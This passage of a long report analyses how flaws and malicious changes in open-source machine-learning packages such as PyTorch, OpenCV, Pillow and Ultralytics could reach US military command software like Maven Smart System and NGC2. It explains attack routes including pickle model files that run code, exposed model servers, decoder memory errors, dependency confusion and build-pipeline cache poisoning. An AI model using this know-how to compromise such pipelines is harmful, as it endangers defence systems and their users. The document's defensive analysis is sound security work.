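# Supply-chain vulnerabilities of machine-learning libraries in military command software

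## What machine-learning software runs inside military command systems, and how does it get there?

Military staffs use command software to follow the situation, choose targets or tasks, and direct their forces. The United States has been adding machine learning to this software since 2017, and some of its allies later began doing the same. Machine-learning programs learn from examples to do tasks such as picking out a vehicle in drone footage. Most developers build these programs on open-source libraries, whose source code anyone may read and reuse, and those libraries depend on other libraries. The finished system's software supply chain includes everyone who writes, packages, stores or delivers any of this code. A mistake or malicious change anywhere in that chain can reach a headquarters' computers without anyone attacking the armed forces directly.

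### The parts and their names

Most of these programs are built on a machine-learning framework, a library that developers use to train and run models. A model here is the file of numbers that training produces. The best-known frameworks are PyTorch and TensorFlow, originally developed at Meta and Google respectively. Both are open source.

Python programmers usually obtain such code as packages, which are units of published code that an installer can fetch by name and version. The main public source of Python packages is the Python Package Index (PyPI). A package that another one needs is called its dependency. PyTorch, for example, lists the text-template library Jinja2 among its requirements, so Jinja2 is a direct dependency of PyTorch. Jinja2 in turn needs a smaller library, MarkupSafe, which is therefore a transitive dependency of PyTorch. The installer fetches MarkupSafe even though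 PyTorch doesn't list it.

Installing PyTorch on Linux for Nvidia's graphics chips brings in about two dozen packages this way. Counting the outside libraries inside the compiled code raises the total. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Just Security's analysis of open-source code in defence technology, reports that machine-learning frameworks have hundreds of upstream dependencies, maintained by authors around the world.

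Packages usually reach a military computer together. A build pipeline, a series of automated steps, fetches them, compiles them where necessary, tests the result and publishes it. The product is often a container image, a file that bundles an application with the libraries and system files it needs, so that it behaves the same way on a developer's laptop and on a server in the field.

Such code can contain accidental flaws or deliberate sabotage, and a defence against accidental flaws may do little against sabotage. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually have a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international catalogue. In *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), the security company Trail of Bits reported five high-severity and three medium-severity problems in YOLOv7, a program that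 finds objects in images. It traced them to a lack of tests, poor input checking, and complete trust in model and configuration files that could come from outside.

A supply-chain compromise, by contrast, is a deliberate malicious change made upstream, in a component, a build or an update. A well-known case involved XZ Utils, a data-compression tool present in most Linux distributions. According to Just Security, a contributor gradually gained a maintainer's powers over three years and then planted a backdoor, which an investigator noticed in 2024 because a computer was using a suspicious amount of processing power.

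### Maven

The best-documented command software that contains machine learning is American. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to bring AI to its forces, which then had far more drone video than analysts to watch it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in soon afterwards and has remained the main industrial partner. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers also read unpublished Palantir documents. It distinguishes Maven, the programme, which includes work on automated target recognition, from Maven Smart System (MSS), the software platform that takes in the programme's detections along with many other feeds.

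Users see MSS as a map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting that CSIS cites. Computer-vision models look for possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each detection with a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detection, compares the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches its effects, all in one interface. People remain responsible for validating the labels. MSS clearly fits the definition of command software because users can see, choose and direct within it. The U.S. Marine Corps also classed it as a "mission command application" in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

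The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during its operation against Iran. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland signed a contract for it at the end of November (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

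MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This leaves fewer sets of components to maintain, but a flaw in one of MSS's components would reach many more staffs at once.

Several organisations put code or models into MSS. Terrill describes the platform as government-owned and developed by Palantir, but the Marine Corps buys licences for it from Palantir, which describes MSS as "powered by the Palantir Platform" in documentation quoted by CSIS. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled production of computer-vision models. Palantir has also shown MSS taking in detections from other companies' AI systems. The platform has relied on Anthropic's Claude for language tasks. In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over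 permitted uses of Claude. That label is a procurement measure and does not refer to a malicious change to code.

### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is building a second large system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that Army officials have complained for years that drones, air defences and vehicles could not pass data to one another. NGC2 is supposed to fix this with a common data layer, through which sensors, weapons and applications from different makers can exchange information.

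Machine learning is already used in military command and control. During exercises in Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained models to search sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decided whether to order fire (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

Since June 2026, Anduril, a defence technology company, has led work on the common data layer. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril contributes its Lattice software, Palantir contributes Foundry, and Raft supplies registries and data-conversion tools. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) lists Striveworks as a fourth builder. Lockheed Martin, which had developed a rival version, now adapts the whole system for the 25th Infantry Division. In October the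 Army named nine more companies, which will share $93.6 million over a year to write applications that run on top of the data layer.

The Army has begun fielding its new command software. Anduril's latest contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starts with I Corps, a formation of four divisions oriented to the Pacific (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Anduril argued that no single company should control all of the Army's command software. Using several suppliers makes it easier for the Army to replace one, but it also adds build pipelines, each with its own choice of packages.

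### Evidence of open-source code

So far, none of this proves that either system uses a particular open-source library. The public evidence varies in strength.

The oldest and most direct statement from a supplier dates from 2018, when Google's part in Project Maven became public. A spokesperson said the company was providing open-source TensorFlow interfaces to "assist in object recognition on unclassified data". *Google's expansion into security* (van Hardeveld, 2025), a thesis whose chapter on TensorFlow was co-written with Marijn Hoijtink, quotes the statement and notes that details of TensorFlow's role in Maven remain unclear. Maven was then a pilot, and Google left it within the year, so the episode shows that Maven began with an open-source framework but not what MSS runs on in 2026.

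Iron Bank, the Defense Department's repository of checked container images, has an image with version 2.6.0 of the machine-learning framework PyTorch. The image contains much more than PyTorch, and Iron Bank's maintenance notice *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch* lists twelve new scanner findings, all outside PyTorch itself. They are in glib2 and systemd, which belong to the underlying Linux system, and in pip, the standard Python installer.

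Iron Bank has a second PyTorch image for arm64, a processor type common in phones and small embedded computers. Its *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch (arm64)* lists 33 findings for that image, again in surrounding tools and in Python. A third image, covered in Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/rapids/rapids-pytorch*, combines PyTorch with RAPIDS, Nvidia's data-science libraries. The notices show that the Pentagon keeps PyTorch ready for its developers, but not which programmes use it. The user could be a logistics office or a research laboratory as easily as a targeting cell.

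The Pentagon's test programme for AI provides similar evidence. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, presents JATIC, a set of Python libraries for checking models. IBM Research introduces defence users to its own open-source library in *DoD Tutorial*, and its reference page *heart_library.estimators.object_detection package* documents a JATIC-compatible detector class for PyTorch. Someone in the defence world evidently has PyTorch detectors to test, but this is only circumstantial evidence about command systems, because test software is not command software.

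Military use of OpenCV, the most widely used open-source library for handling images and video, is less well documented. Just Security states that developers embed it in drones, and that "this type" of software is increasingly used for target recognition and drone guidance on the battlefield in Ukraine. That describes a class of software and does not link OpenCV to a named weapon or command system. The same analysis mentions Palantir's disclosure that vulnerabilities in open-source dependencies may expose its systems to cyberattack. The disclosure covers the whole company, so it does not show which of those dependencies are in MSS.

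### What one can infer without a parts list

Full component lists for MSS and NGC2 are not public. That leaves the outside observer with inferences, some much safer than others.

It is fairly safe to infer that open-source machine-learning code had a part in making both systems. Both use trained models to find targets, the Pentagon stocks PyTorch, and building a modern detector without any of the open frameworks would be an odd and expensive choice. It is less safe to conclude that PyTorch runs on the machines in the field, because developers often train a model in one framework and convert it to another format for use. The project description for YOLOv5, another object detector, lists a chain of conversions from PyTorch to three other formats, according to the copy in the open-source catalogue ecosyste.ms. After a conversion, the framework may remain only in the contractor's training environment.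 A compromise there could still corrupt the model but would not put PyTorch's code in the command post. Nobody outside the programmes can name the particular packages and versions with confidence.

Incidents among civilian users show what can go wrong with a package's code, but not how often it goes wrong in armed forces. The same release contains the same flaw in a hospital and in a headquarters, unless someone has patched one of the copies. But whether an attacker can reach the flaw depends on how the program uses the package, what data the package receives and which networks the program connects to, and a military system may differ greatly from a civilian one in these respects.

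### A hypothetical detector and its route to a command post

Suppose a contractor builds a detector that finds vehicles in drone video and displays them to command-post staff. OpenCV splits the video into frames. The Ultralytics package supplies a YOLO detection model, which draws a box around each vehicle, and PyTorch runs the model's calculations. The contractor delivers all of this software as one container image. These components are real, but no public record shows an armed force fielding this combination.

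The combination is plausible because many civilian developers choose it. The scanning service Spectra Assure, on its page *ultralytics*, counts about 140 million downloads of the Ultralytics package and lists 580 other packages that depend on it. Automated pipelines download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller. The package's AGPL-3.0 licence might deter a real contractor, because it obliges anyone who passes on a program built with the package to offer the recipients the source code, unless they have negotiated other terms.

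The software's route into command systems begins with the people who write it. Large companies pay many of PyTorch's developers, and Ultralytics is a company, but further down the supply chain a single volunteer may maintain a small library that thousands of products need. Anyone can propose a change to such a library, but only its maintainers, or someone who has obtained their access, legitimately or not, can accept it.

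Publishing a library on PyPI is a separate step from releasing its source code. A person or an automated account with upload rights sends a finished file to the index under a name and version number, and nothing in that step requires the file to match the public source code. The people who publish a library may also be different from those who wrote it. Python users install OpenCV through *opencv-python*, which ecosyste.ms lists as a "wrapper package" with its own repository, so a change can enter through either OpenCV or the wrapper. PyPI's administrators could also alter what the index serves. Trail of Bits found in *Our audit of PyPI* (2023) that the index itself runs partly on third-party packages hosted on PyPI.

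The contractor's build pipeline then fetches OpenCV, PyTorch, the Ultralytics package and all their dependencies, adds the contractor's own code and a trained model, and packs the result into the container image. At this point the contractor's engineers, the pipeline's administrators and the makers of its tools can all change the code. Some packages run their own code during installation, which gives their outside developers a brief opportunity to act inside the contractor's network. The model may come from a separate source. Developers commonly download datasets, model files and configuration files from public sources such as PyTorch Hub, as Trail of Bits observed in its review of YOLOv7, and whoever controls those files can also affect the product.

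The contractor then submits the image to a military repository such as Iron Bank. The DoD's *DevSecOps Enterprise Container Hardening Guide* describes the aim as securing containers in a common repository "for everyone to use". Iron Bank's PyTorch notices show that a contributor fixes each finding or justifies in writing why it should remain, and Iron Bank's staff review the response before accepting it. In this example the contractor is the contributor and can still change the contents of the image, while the staff can refuse it or send it back. A contractor may also start from the repository's own PyTorch image and add the detector to it. A flaw in that image would then pass to every product built on it.

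Finally, somebody has to install the image on the machine in the command post and replace it when a new version arrives. In NGC2, Anduril and Palantir supply the software deployment tools, and the lead contractor for each division tailors applications and algorithms to what the unit needs, according to the U.S. Army. If the detector were delivered through that system, those companies and the unit's own administrators could alter what runs. The model might change again after delivery, because the Army wants developers and soldiers to be able to "fine-tune models at the edge", as its acquisition chief for command and control told Heininger. A corrected version of the volunteer's small library would have to go through every step again, and the command post would keep running the old copy until the new one arrived.

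## How do flaws in a framework or its dependencies become openings for an attacker?

### The dependency tree

An engineer building the drone-video detector might request only OpenCV, PyTorch and Ultralytics. The installer, pip, finds the other packages they need. Each package lists its direct dependencies and the versions it accepts. For example, "==" accepts one exact version, and ">=" accepts that version or any later one. Pip reads each requested package's list, then the lists of the packages named there, and continues until it has found every dependency. This produces a dependency tree, with the requested packages at the top and their transitive dependencies below.

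Several branches of the dependency tree often lead to the same package. If one library needs version 1.5 or later of a package and another needs 1.7 or later, pip must install 1.7 or later. If two requirements contradict each other, pip goes back to an earlier choice and tries a different version. It normally picks the newest version that fits, but if the machine already has an older one that satisfies the requirements, pip keeps it. A flaw can therefore remain on the machine long after the package's maintainers have published a fix.

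In *PyPitfall*, Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025) measured how often these dependency trees allow versions with known vulnerabilities. They simulated installing the latest version of each of 616,266 PyPI packages with pip's resolver, which produced a usable tree for 378,573 of them. The average package had 2.6 direct dependencies and about 130 transitive ones, counting a library again each time it appeared on another branch. Most trees were shallow, but one cloud-computing package had 49 dependencies across 22 levels.

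The researchers then compared the trees with 67 CVE entries for Python libraries. If every version that a requirement accepts has the vulnerability, any successful installation includes the flaw, and the researchers call this a guaranteed exposure. If only some of the accepted versions have it, they call it a potential exposure. For example, PyTorch's developers fixed one flaw in version 2.6. A package that requires exactly version 2.5 has a guaranteed exposure to that flaw, while one that accepts version 2.0 or later has a potential exposure.

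They found 4,655 packages with guaranteed exposures, about 1.2% of those resolved, and another 141,044, or 37%, with potential ones. The vulnerable package was on average about four levels down the dependency tree for guaranteed exposures and six for potential ones. One library for web requests, urllib3, was involved in 41% of the guaranteed exposures and 71% of the potential ones.

The larger figure probably overstates the danger. The matching program compared each parent's requirement separately, so it could count a version that another branch of the same tree rules out. A fresh installation would also usually pick a newer, corrected version. But 67 vulnerabilities are a small sample, and the trees that failed to resolve may contain more. The study also used only metadata and did not test whether a package ever calls the flawed code.

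*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 public code repositories for language models. Of the 33 that listed their dependencies in a configuration file, 25 accepted at least one version with a known vulnerability. Specifying an exact version helped only a little, since 19.8% of exact versions were vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of version ranges. Much of this is research code that gets little maintenance, and only nine of the 52 projects had merged any changes related to vulnerabilities.

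The same study traced 890 vulnerabilities in the packages these projects use. Half had been in released versions for more than 56.2 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. A component that passes a scan today may therefore contain a flaw that becomes public years later. The most common type, with 262 cases, was denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or stop responding. Only 29 cases let an attacker run arbitrary code. TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities from 2021, though such counts also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws.

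The detector's dependency tree would be larger than the two dozen or so packages that PyTorch brings in. Ultralytics, for example, uses the requests library to download files, and requests needs urllib3, so the detector would contain urllib3 even if it never opened a web connection in the command post. To exploit a flaw in such a package, an attacker has to get input to the faulty code. In machine-learning software, that input is usually a model file, a network message or a piece of imagery. The documented cases come from software with mostly civilian users, so applying them to a command post is an inference.

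### Model files that run code

PyTorch has traditionally saved trained models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild those objects. Most instructions are harmless, such as creating a list or putting a number into it. Others make the loader import a named Python function and call it with particular arguments, and that function can be one that runs operating-system commands. Whoever wrote the file can then do anything on the machine that the loading program is allowed to do, and the model may work normally afterwards.

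PyTorch's developers added a restricted way of loading models, selected with the setting "weights_only=True". BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains that it was supposed to admit only simple data types, such as dictionaries, lists and tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model). A file that referenced some other function should have produced an error.

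In April 2025 it was disclosed that a malicious file could run code even when PyTorch's restricted loading setting was on. According to *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, the flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. The discoverer points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had described restricted loading as safe, so the flaw exposed users who had taken the recommended precaution. Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO package, advised its users in a *Community Notice* to upgrade PyTorch if they could and to load models only from official, trusted sources.

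A second flaw in restricted loading followed in January 2026. The loader did not properly check some pickle instructions, or whether a file held as much data as it declared. A crafted model could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026). A list of permitted data types offers little protection against such errors, because a file can contain only permitted types and still misdescribe its contents. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

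Old versions remain in use after such fixes. The Linux distribution Debian's tracking page, *CVE-2026-24747*, lists its PyTorch 2.6.0 package as vulnerable to the 2026 flaw, although that version fixed the 2025 one. Iron Bank's PyTorch 2.6.0 image would also be in the affected range, unless its maintainers have patched or replaced it. Whether any command system uses that image is not public.

Keras, a library closely tied to TensorFlow, has had a related problem. It lets developers store small Python functions inside a model, and these can also run when the model loads. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, report that Keras has since added a safe mode. However, they also report that a file in the older format can make an up-to-date copy fall back on the unsafe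 loading code.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines how many projects use unsafe model files. The study started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. A search for the models' names on the code-hosting site GitHub found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. Some of those repositories also published packages, 185 in total, most of which were container images.

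These numbers measure exposure, not attacks. The most referenced model is a test file that developers use in automated checks. The flagged model that others adapted most often, with 100 direct derivatives, was YOLO11 from Ultralytics' own account. Its warning probably reflects how the file stores the model rather than sabotage. Nguyen and his co-authors note that a flagged model poses little practical risk if nobody loads it.

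The way programmers load the models is more worrying. The researchers searched 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories for recurring patterns of use and found none that checked where a model came from or removed dangerous content before loading it. Some programmers had switched on an option that lets the model's publisher supply extra code to run. Because the search was for common patterns, it could have missed a check that only a few projects make. It also covered only public code, and a defence contractor may be more careful. Safer formats exist, such as safetensors, which stores the model's numbers without any instructions to execute, but people have been slow to adopt them. Of 24 models derived from one flagged text classifier, only four had moved to safetensors.

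To attack the detector this way, an attacker would have to control a model file that somebody loads. Drone video would not work, because the detector does not pass video to the model loader. A malicious file is more likely to enter through the contractor's network, where engineers might retrain a public YOLO model on military imagery. It could then run code in the build environment and alter the product before Iron Bank's staff saw it. An attacker could also target updated models on their way to the field, particularly if units retrain models themselves. Converting the finished model to a format without pickle would protect the command post from the loader's flaws, but it would not protect the contractor's machines.

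### Model servers and copied code

Many AI products run the model in a server, a program that receives text or images over a network and sends back the model's output. A large model may also run as several processes on several machines, which constantly exchange data. Developers tend to trust this internal traffic. Pickle is a convenient format for it because almost any Python object can be pickled, but loading a pickled message is as dangerous as loading a pickled file.

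In 2024 researchers at the security company Oligo found this weakness in Meta's Llama Stack, software for running language models. Llama Stack used the messaging library ZeroMQ to accept pickled objects without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could connect might run code on the server. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the team then found nearly the same lines in servers from other organisations, because developers had copied code, sometimes whole files, from one project to the next. The faulty file in SGLang, a popular server for language models, begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, another such server.

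The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) covered Oligo's findings in November 2025, by which time the projects had responded in different ways:

| Software | Developer | CVE number | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with the text format JSON |
| vLLM | Open-source project | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
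| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Max Server | Modular | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with the data format msgpack |
| SGLang | Open-source project | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, for research | None | No fix |

Copied code is harder to track than a dependency because pip has no record of where a copied file came from. A fix to the original doesn't reach the copy, so somebody has to notice the resemblance, as Oligo did. Even then, as the last two rows show, the flaw can remain and have no CVE number for a scanner to look up. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working AI servers, but ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the count doesn't show how many were vulnerable.

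LMCache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so that servers can reuse them, rebuilt objects from network data unsafely. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that an attacker needed no password to exploit this if the administrator had given the server an address that other machines could reach. No fix existed then, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists version 0.5.6 as the first without the flaw.

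Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which can run models from several frameworks, had a flaw that let an attacker bypass its login check and possibly run code, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), a Croatian government record that gives the flaw a severity of 9.8. In May, Nvidia told users to install release 26.03 or later, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). By September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed further vulnerabilities in releases up to 26.06, so administrators who had installed 26.03 had to update again.

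Other servers had flaws in the same period. A record published in November describes one in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. An attacker without a password could write to the server's memory through the component that shares work between machines, and could then crash the server or run code on it. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no known attacks. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that an attacker could use up a vLLM server's memory through its support for one family of image-reading models. That flaw gives no control over the machine, but it would let an attacker choose when a staff that relied on the server lost it.

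To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker must be able to send messages to the server. The hypothetical detector runs PyTorch inside its own program and has no such server, so an attacker could not use these flaws against it. That would change if the contractor put the model on a Triton server shared by several command-post applications. An intruder who had taken over any machine allowed to contact that server could then attack it, and a system as widely connected as NGC2 might have many such machines. Which model servers NGC2 uses, if any, is not public.

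### Memory errors in image and video decoders

Python checks that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. PyTorch, OpenCV and Pillow, Python's most widely used image library, do their most demanding work in compiled C or C++ code, where programmers have to write many of those checks themselves. If a check is missing and a file contains a larger picture than the decoder reserved space for, the extra data overwrites whatever lies next in memory. The program usually crashes, but an attacker who knows the memory layout may be able to overwrite something that controls what the program does next.

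The documented case that most resembles the drone-video detector is again in vLLM, which can also serve models that interpret video. A user sends a link, and vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV. OpenCV relies on FFmpeg, a video library included in its package but not listed in pip's dependency tree. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames. Such a frame can store brightness at full resolution and colour at a quarter of the size. A malicious file could make the decoder write the brightness data into the space meant for colour, which had room for only a quarter of it.

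That alone would probably have caused a crash, because operating systems place data at unpredictable positions in memory. An attacker could get round this protection in vLLM by sending an invalid image, because the server returned Pillow's error message, which included a memory address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the official US record, the address reduced the attacker's guesses from four billion to about eight. Together the two flaws let an outsider run commands on the server by sending it a video link, and by default the server didn't ask for a password. Servers that did not offer a video model were unaffected.

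vLLM's developers corrected the video part by moving to a repaired release of OpenCV, as OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains. The underlying fault appears to be one that FFmpeg's developers already knew about. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951* describes the same error in the same decoder and dates its disclosure to September 2025. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows how unevenly the correction spread: the Linux distribution fixed the FFmpeg in its 24.04 release but judged the change too intrusive for three older ones. A machine can have one copy of FFmpeg from the operating system and another inside OpenCV, and each needs its own update.

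Similar flaws affect other software that prepares images for a model. heise online's *AI Tools* reported that attackers could run malicious code through DALI, Nvidia's library for processing images and video, although there was no sign that anyone had done so.

Outside data reaches this kind of code in the detector because every frame of drone video passes through OpenCV before PyTorch analyses it. But an attacker must control the bytes of the video, not just what the camera sees. A strange pattern painted on a vehicle might fool the model, but the drone's encoder would still produce a well-formed video. To deliver a malformed one, the attacker would have to take over a drone or its video link, or get staff to open a prepared file, for instance from a captured memory card.

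Even then, the vLLM attack would probably not work unchanged. The detector might accept only the video format that its drones use and never call the JPEG 2000 decoder. It also shows its results to staff and would not need to send error messages back to the source of the video, so the attacker would lack the memory address. A crash would be more likely, and could be serious in a command post. Smith and Ingram argue that intruders who attack AI components may try to slow a system down, flood it with false detections or make it less accurate, as well as steal data or move deeper into the network.

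### Why a listed vulnerability may not be exploitable

A vulnerability scanner typically compares the names and versions of the components in a container image with public lists of flaws. A match means the flawed code is probably present. An attacker can exploit it only if the program runs that code on data the attacker can influence, in a configuration that exposes the flaw. Engineers describe such code as reachable.

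Several flaws in Pillow show how much depends on the conditions. Its maintainers fixed them in version 13.0.0 in October 2026, and The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) describes what each one requires:

- In the first, Pillow passes the name of an image file to Ghostscript, a separate program, without checking it. The attacker must be able to choose the file name, and the machine must have Ghostscript.
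- A second can run commands as soon as a program opens a crafted image, but only if an optional package called olefile is present. Pillow recognises the format from the file's contents, so filtering by file extension doesn't help.
- A third dates from 2013 and matters when a program saves a compressed TIFF image to memory. On its own it caused a crash, and the people who reported it needed another flaw to run code.
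- Anthropic found a fourth with its model Claude. It crashes programs that make a thumbnail of a certain kind of JPEG.

Pillow is probably in the detector's dependency tree, because most machine-learning projects install it. A scan of an older version could therefore report all four flaws, including two that could let an attacker run code without using another flaw. But the detector takes its frames from OpenCV, not Pillow, and would have little reason to include Ghostscript or olefile, so quite possibly none of the four would be reachable. The contractor would have to check each flaw, and the answer could change. If a later version of the display made thumbnails of images from outside, an attacker could use the fourth flaw.

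Severity scores describe a flaw in general, so they do not show how dangerous it is in a particular product. Experts also score the same flaw differently. Pillow's maintainers call the file-name problem moderate because the attacker has to control the name, while GitHub's entry in the CVE catalogue rates it 9.2 out of 10. The flaw in Meta's Llama Stack has scores of 6.3 and 9.3.

Records of real attacks are more informative, but they have gaps. According to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the 2026 PyTorch flaw three days after its publication, recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack. This is some reassurance for a company worried about mass attacks by criminals, but less for an armed force, whose most capable opponents would try to use a flaw against a few chosen targets without anyone noticing.

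Engineers can also misjudge which software an attacker can reach. Ray is a framework for spreading machine-learning work across many processors, and developers often run it on their own computers, where outsiders appear unable to reach it. In November 2025 it became public that a malicious website or advertisement could make a developer's browser send commands to Ray on the same machine. Ray's filter against browser traffic failed to stop requests from Firefox and Safari. In August 2026, CISA reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026).

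If one of the contractor's engineers trained the detector's model with Ray and browsed the web on the same computer, an attacker could get into the development network through that computer. Ray would not need to be in the finished container image, so a scan of that image would not reveal the opening.

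## How have attackers inserted malicious code into machine-learning packages?

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker writes the harmful code and victims install it themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to find an accidental flaw or a way to reach it. Four cases between 2022 and 2026 show how this happened to packages that machine-learning developers use. Applying these cases to command software is again an inference.

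### Misleading names and injected code

Anyone can create a project on PyPI, and about 700 to 800 new ones appear every day. Most malware on the index arrives as a new package, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*, which covers two attacks in March 2026. Some attackers practice typosquatting, which means choosing a name a letter or two different from a popular package's and waiting for somebody to mistype the popular name. Others share their package with people and hope they install it.

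Typosquatting is one form of name confusion, in which a person or an installer selects the attacker's package instead of the intended one because of its name. Another form, dependency confusion, works even when the name is typed correctly. The attacker publishes a package under the same name as somebody else's, but in a different index, and the installer picks the attacker's version.

Checking the spelling of a package's name helps developers avoid typosquats, but it doesn't protect them from malicious code added to a new release of a package that already has many users. The release appears on the project's usual page, and users receive it as a routine update. The attacker must first gain the ability to alter or publish the project's releases, which is harder than registering a name. According to PyPI, attackers can do this by exploiting a weakness in the project's repository, release process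 or login, or by stealing access tokens from developers who have installed earlier malware. Neither method takes the years that the XZ Utils attacker spent becoming a maintainer.

### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch's developers publish stable releases and "nightly" builds, which are previews made from the newest source code. In 2022 the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which contained Triton, a tool for writing fast programs for graphics chips. This Triton is unrelated to Nvidia's Triton Inference Server. PyTorch's developers distributed torchtriton from their own package index and had not registered the name on PyPI.

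The attacker therefore needed no password, token or access to PyTorch's systems, only the unclaimed name. In late December somebody uploaded a different package called torchtriton to PyPI. When pip found the name in both places, the PyPI package took precedence (PyTorch, 2022). Anyone who used pip to install a nightly build for Linux between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package along with the genuine PyTorch. AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, classes this as dependency confusion. The attack worked because pip searched for torchtriton by name and did not check who had published it.

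The false package included a compiled program that read the computer's name, the list of user accounts and the environment variables, which are settings that programs pass to one another and which often include passwords or access tokens. It also copied up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and the keys for logging in to other computers through SSH, the standard tool for remote access. It sent all of this out in encrypted DNS queries. Computers use DNS to look up internet addresses, and many firewalls let these lookups through.

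The program ran only when someone's code imported (loaded) triton. PyTorch does not import triton by default, so some people who installed the false package probably never ran the program. The attack did not affect users of PyTorch's stable releases.

PyTorch's maintainers learned of the false package on 30 December, five days after the first affected installations. They removed the nightly builds that depended on it, renamed their own package pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. The person behind the false package later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the collected data (Wiz, 2022), but outsiders cannot verify the deletion.

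A defence contractor would be unlikely to deliver a nightly build to a command post, although an engineer might try one out. The attack method is a more lasting concern than the package. Many companies keep private packages in their own index and let pip look on PyPI for everything else. An outsider who learned the name of one of the contractor's private packages, perhaps from an error message or a published configuration file, could register that name on PyPI and wait for the contractor's build pipeline to fetch the wrong copy.

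### Ultralytics, December 2024

The attack on Ultralytics required access to the project's build pipeline. Its developers use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated steps in response to events in a code repository, such as an outsider proposing a change. The attacker got in through a script injection flaw, a type that Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) describes as already known and reported. This flaw arises when a pipeline copies text that outsiders control, such as the title of a proposed change, into a command. The pipeline may then run part of that text as an instruction.

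From there the attacker reached the build cache, which stores files from earlier runs so that the pipeline doesn't have to download or compile them again. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker targeted the cache used to build the Ultralytics package. The pipeline then published the result as a normal release, version 8.3.41, on 4 December. The attack exploited the pipeline's reliance on its cache and users' assumption that the package on PyPI matched the public source code on GitHub.

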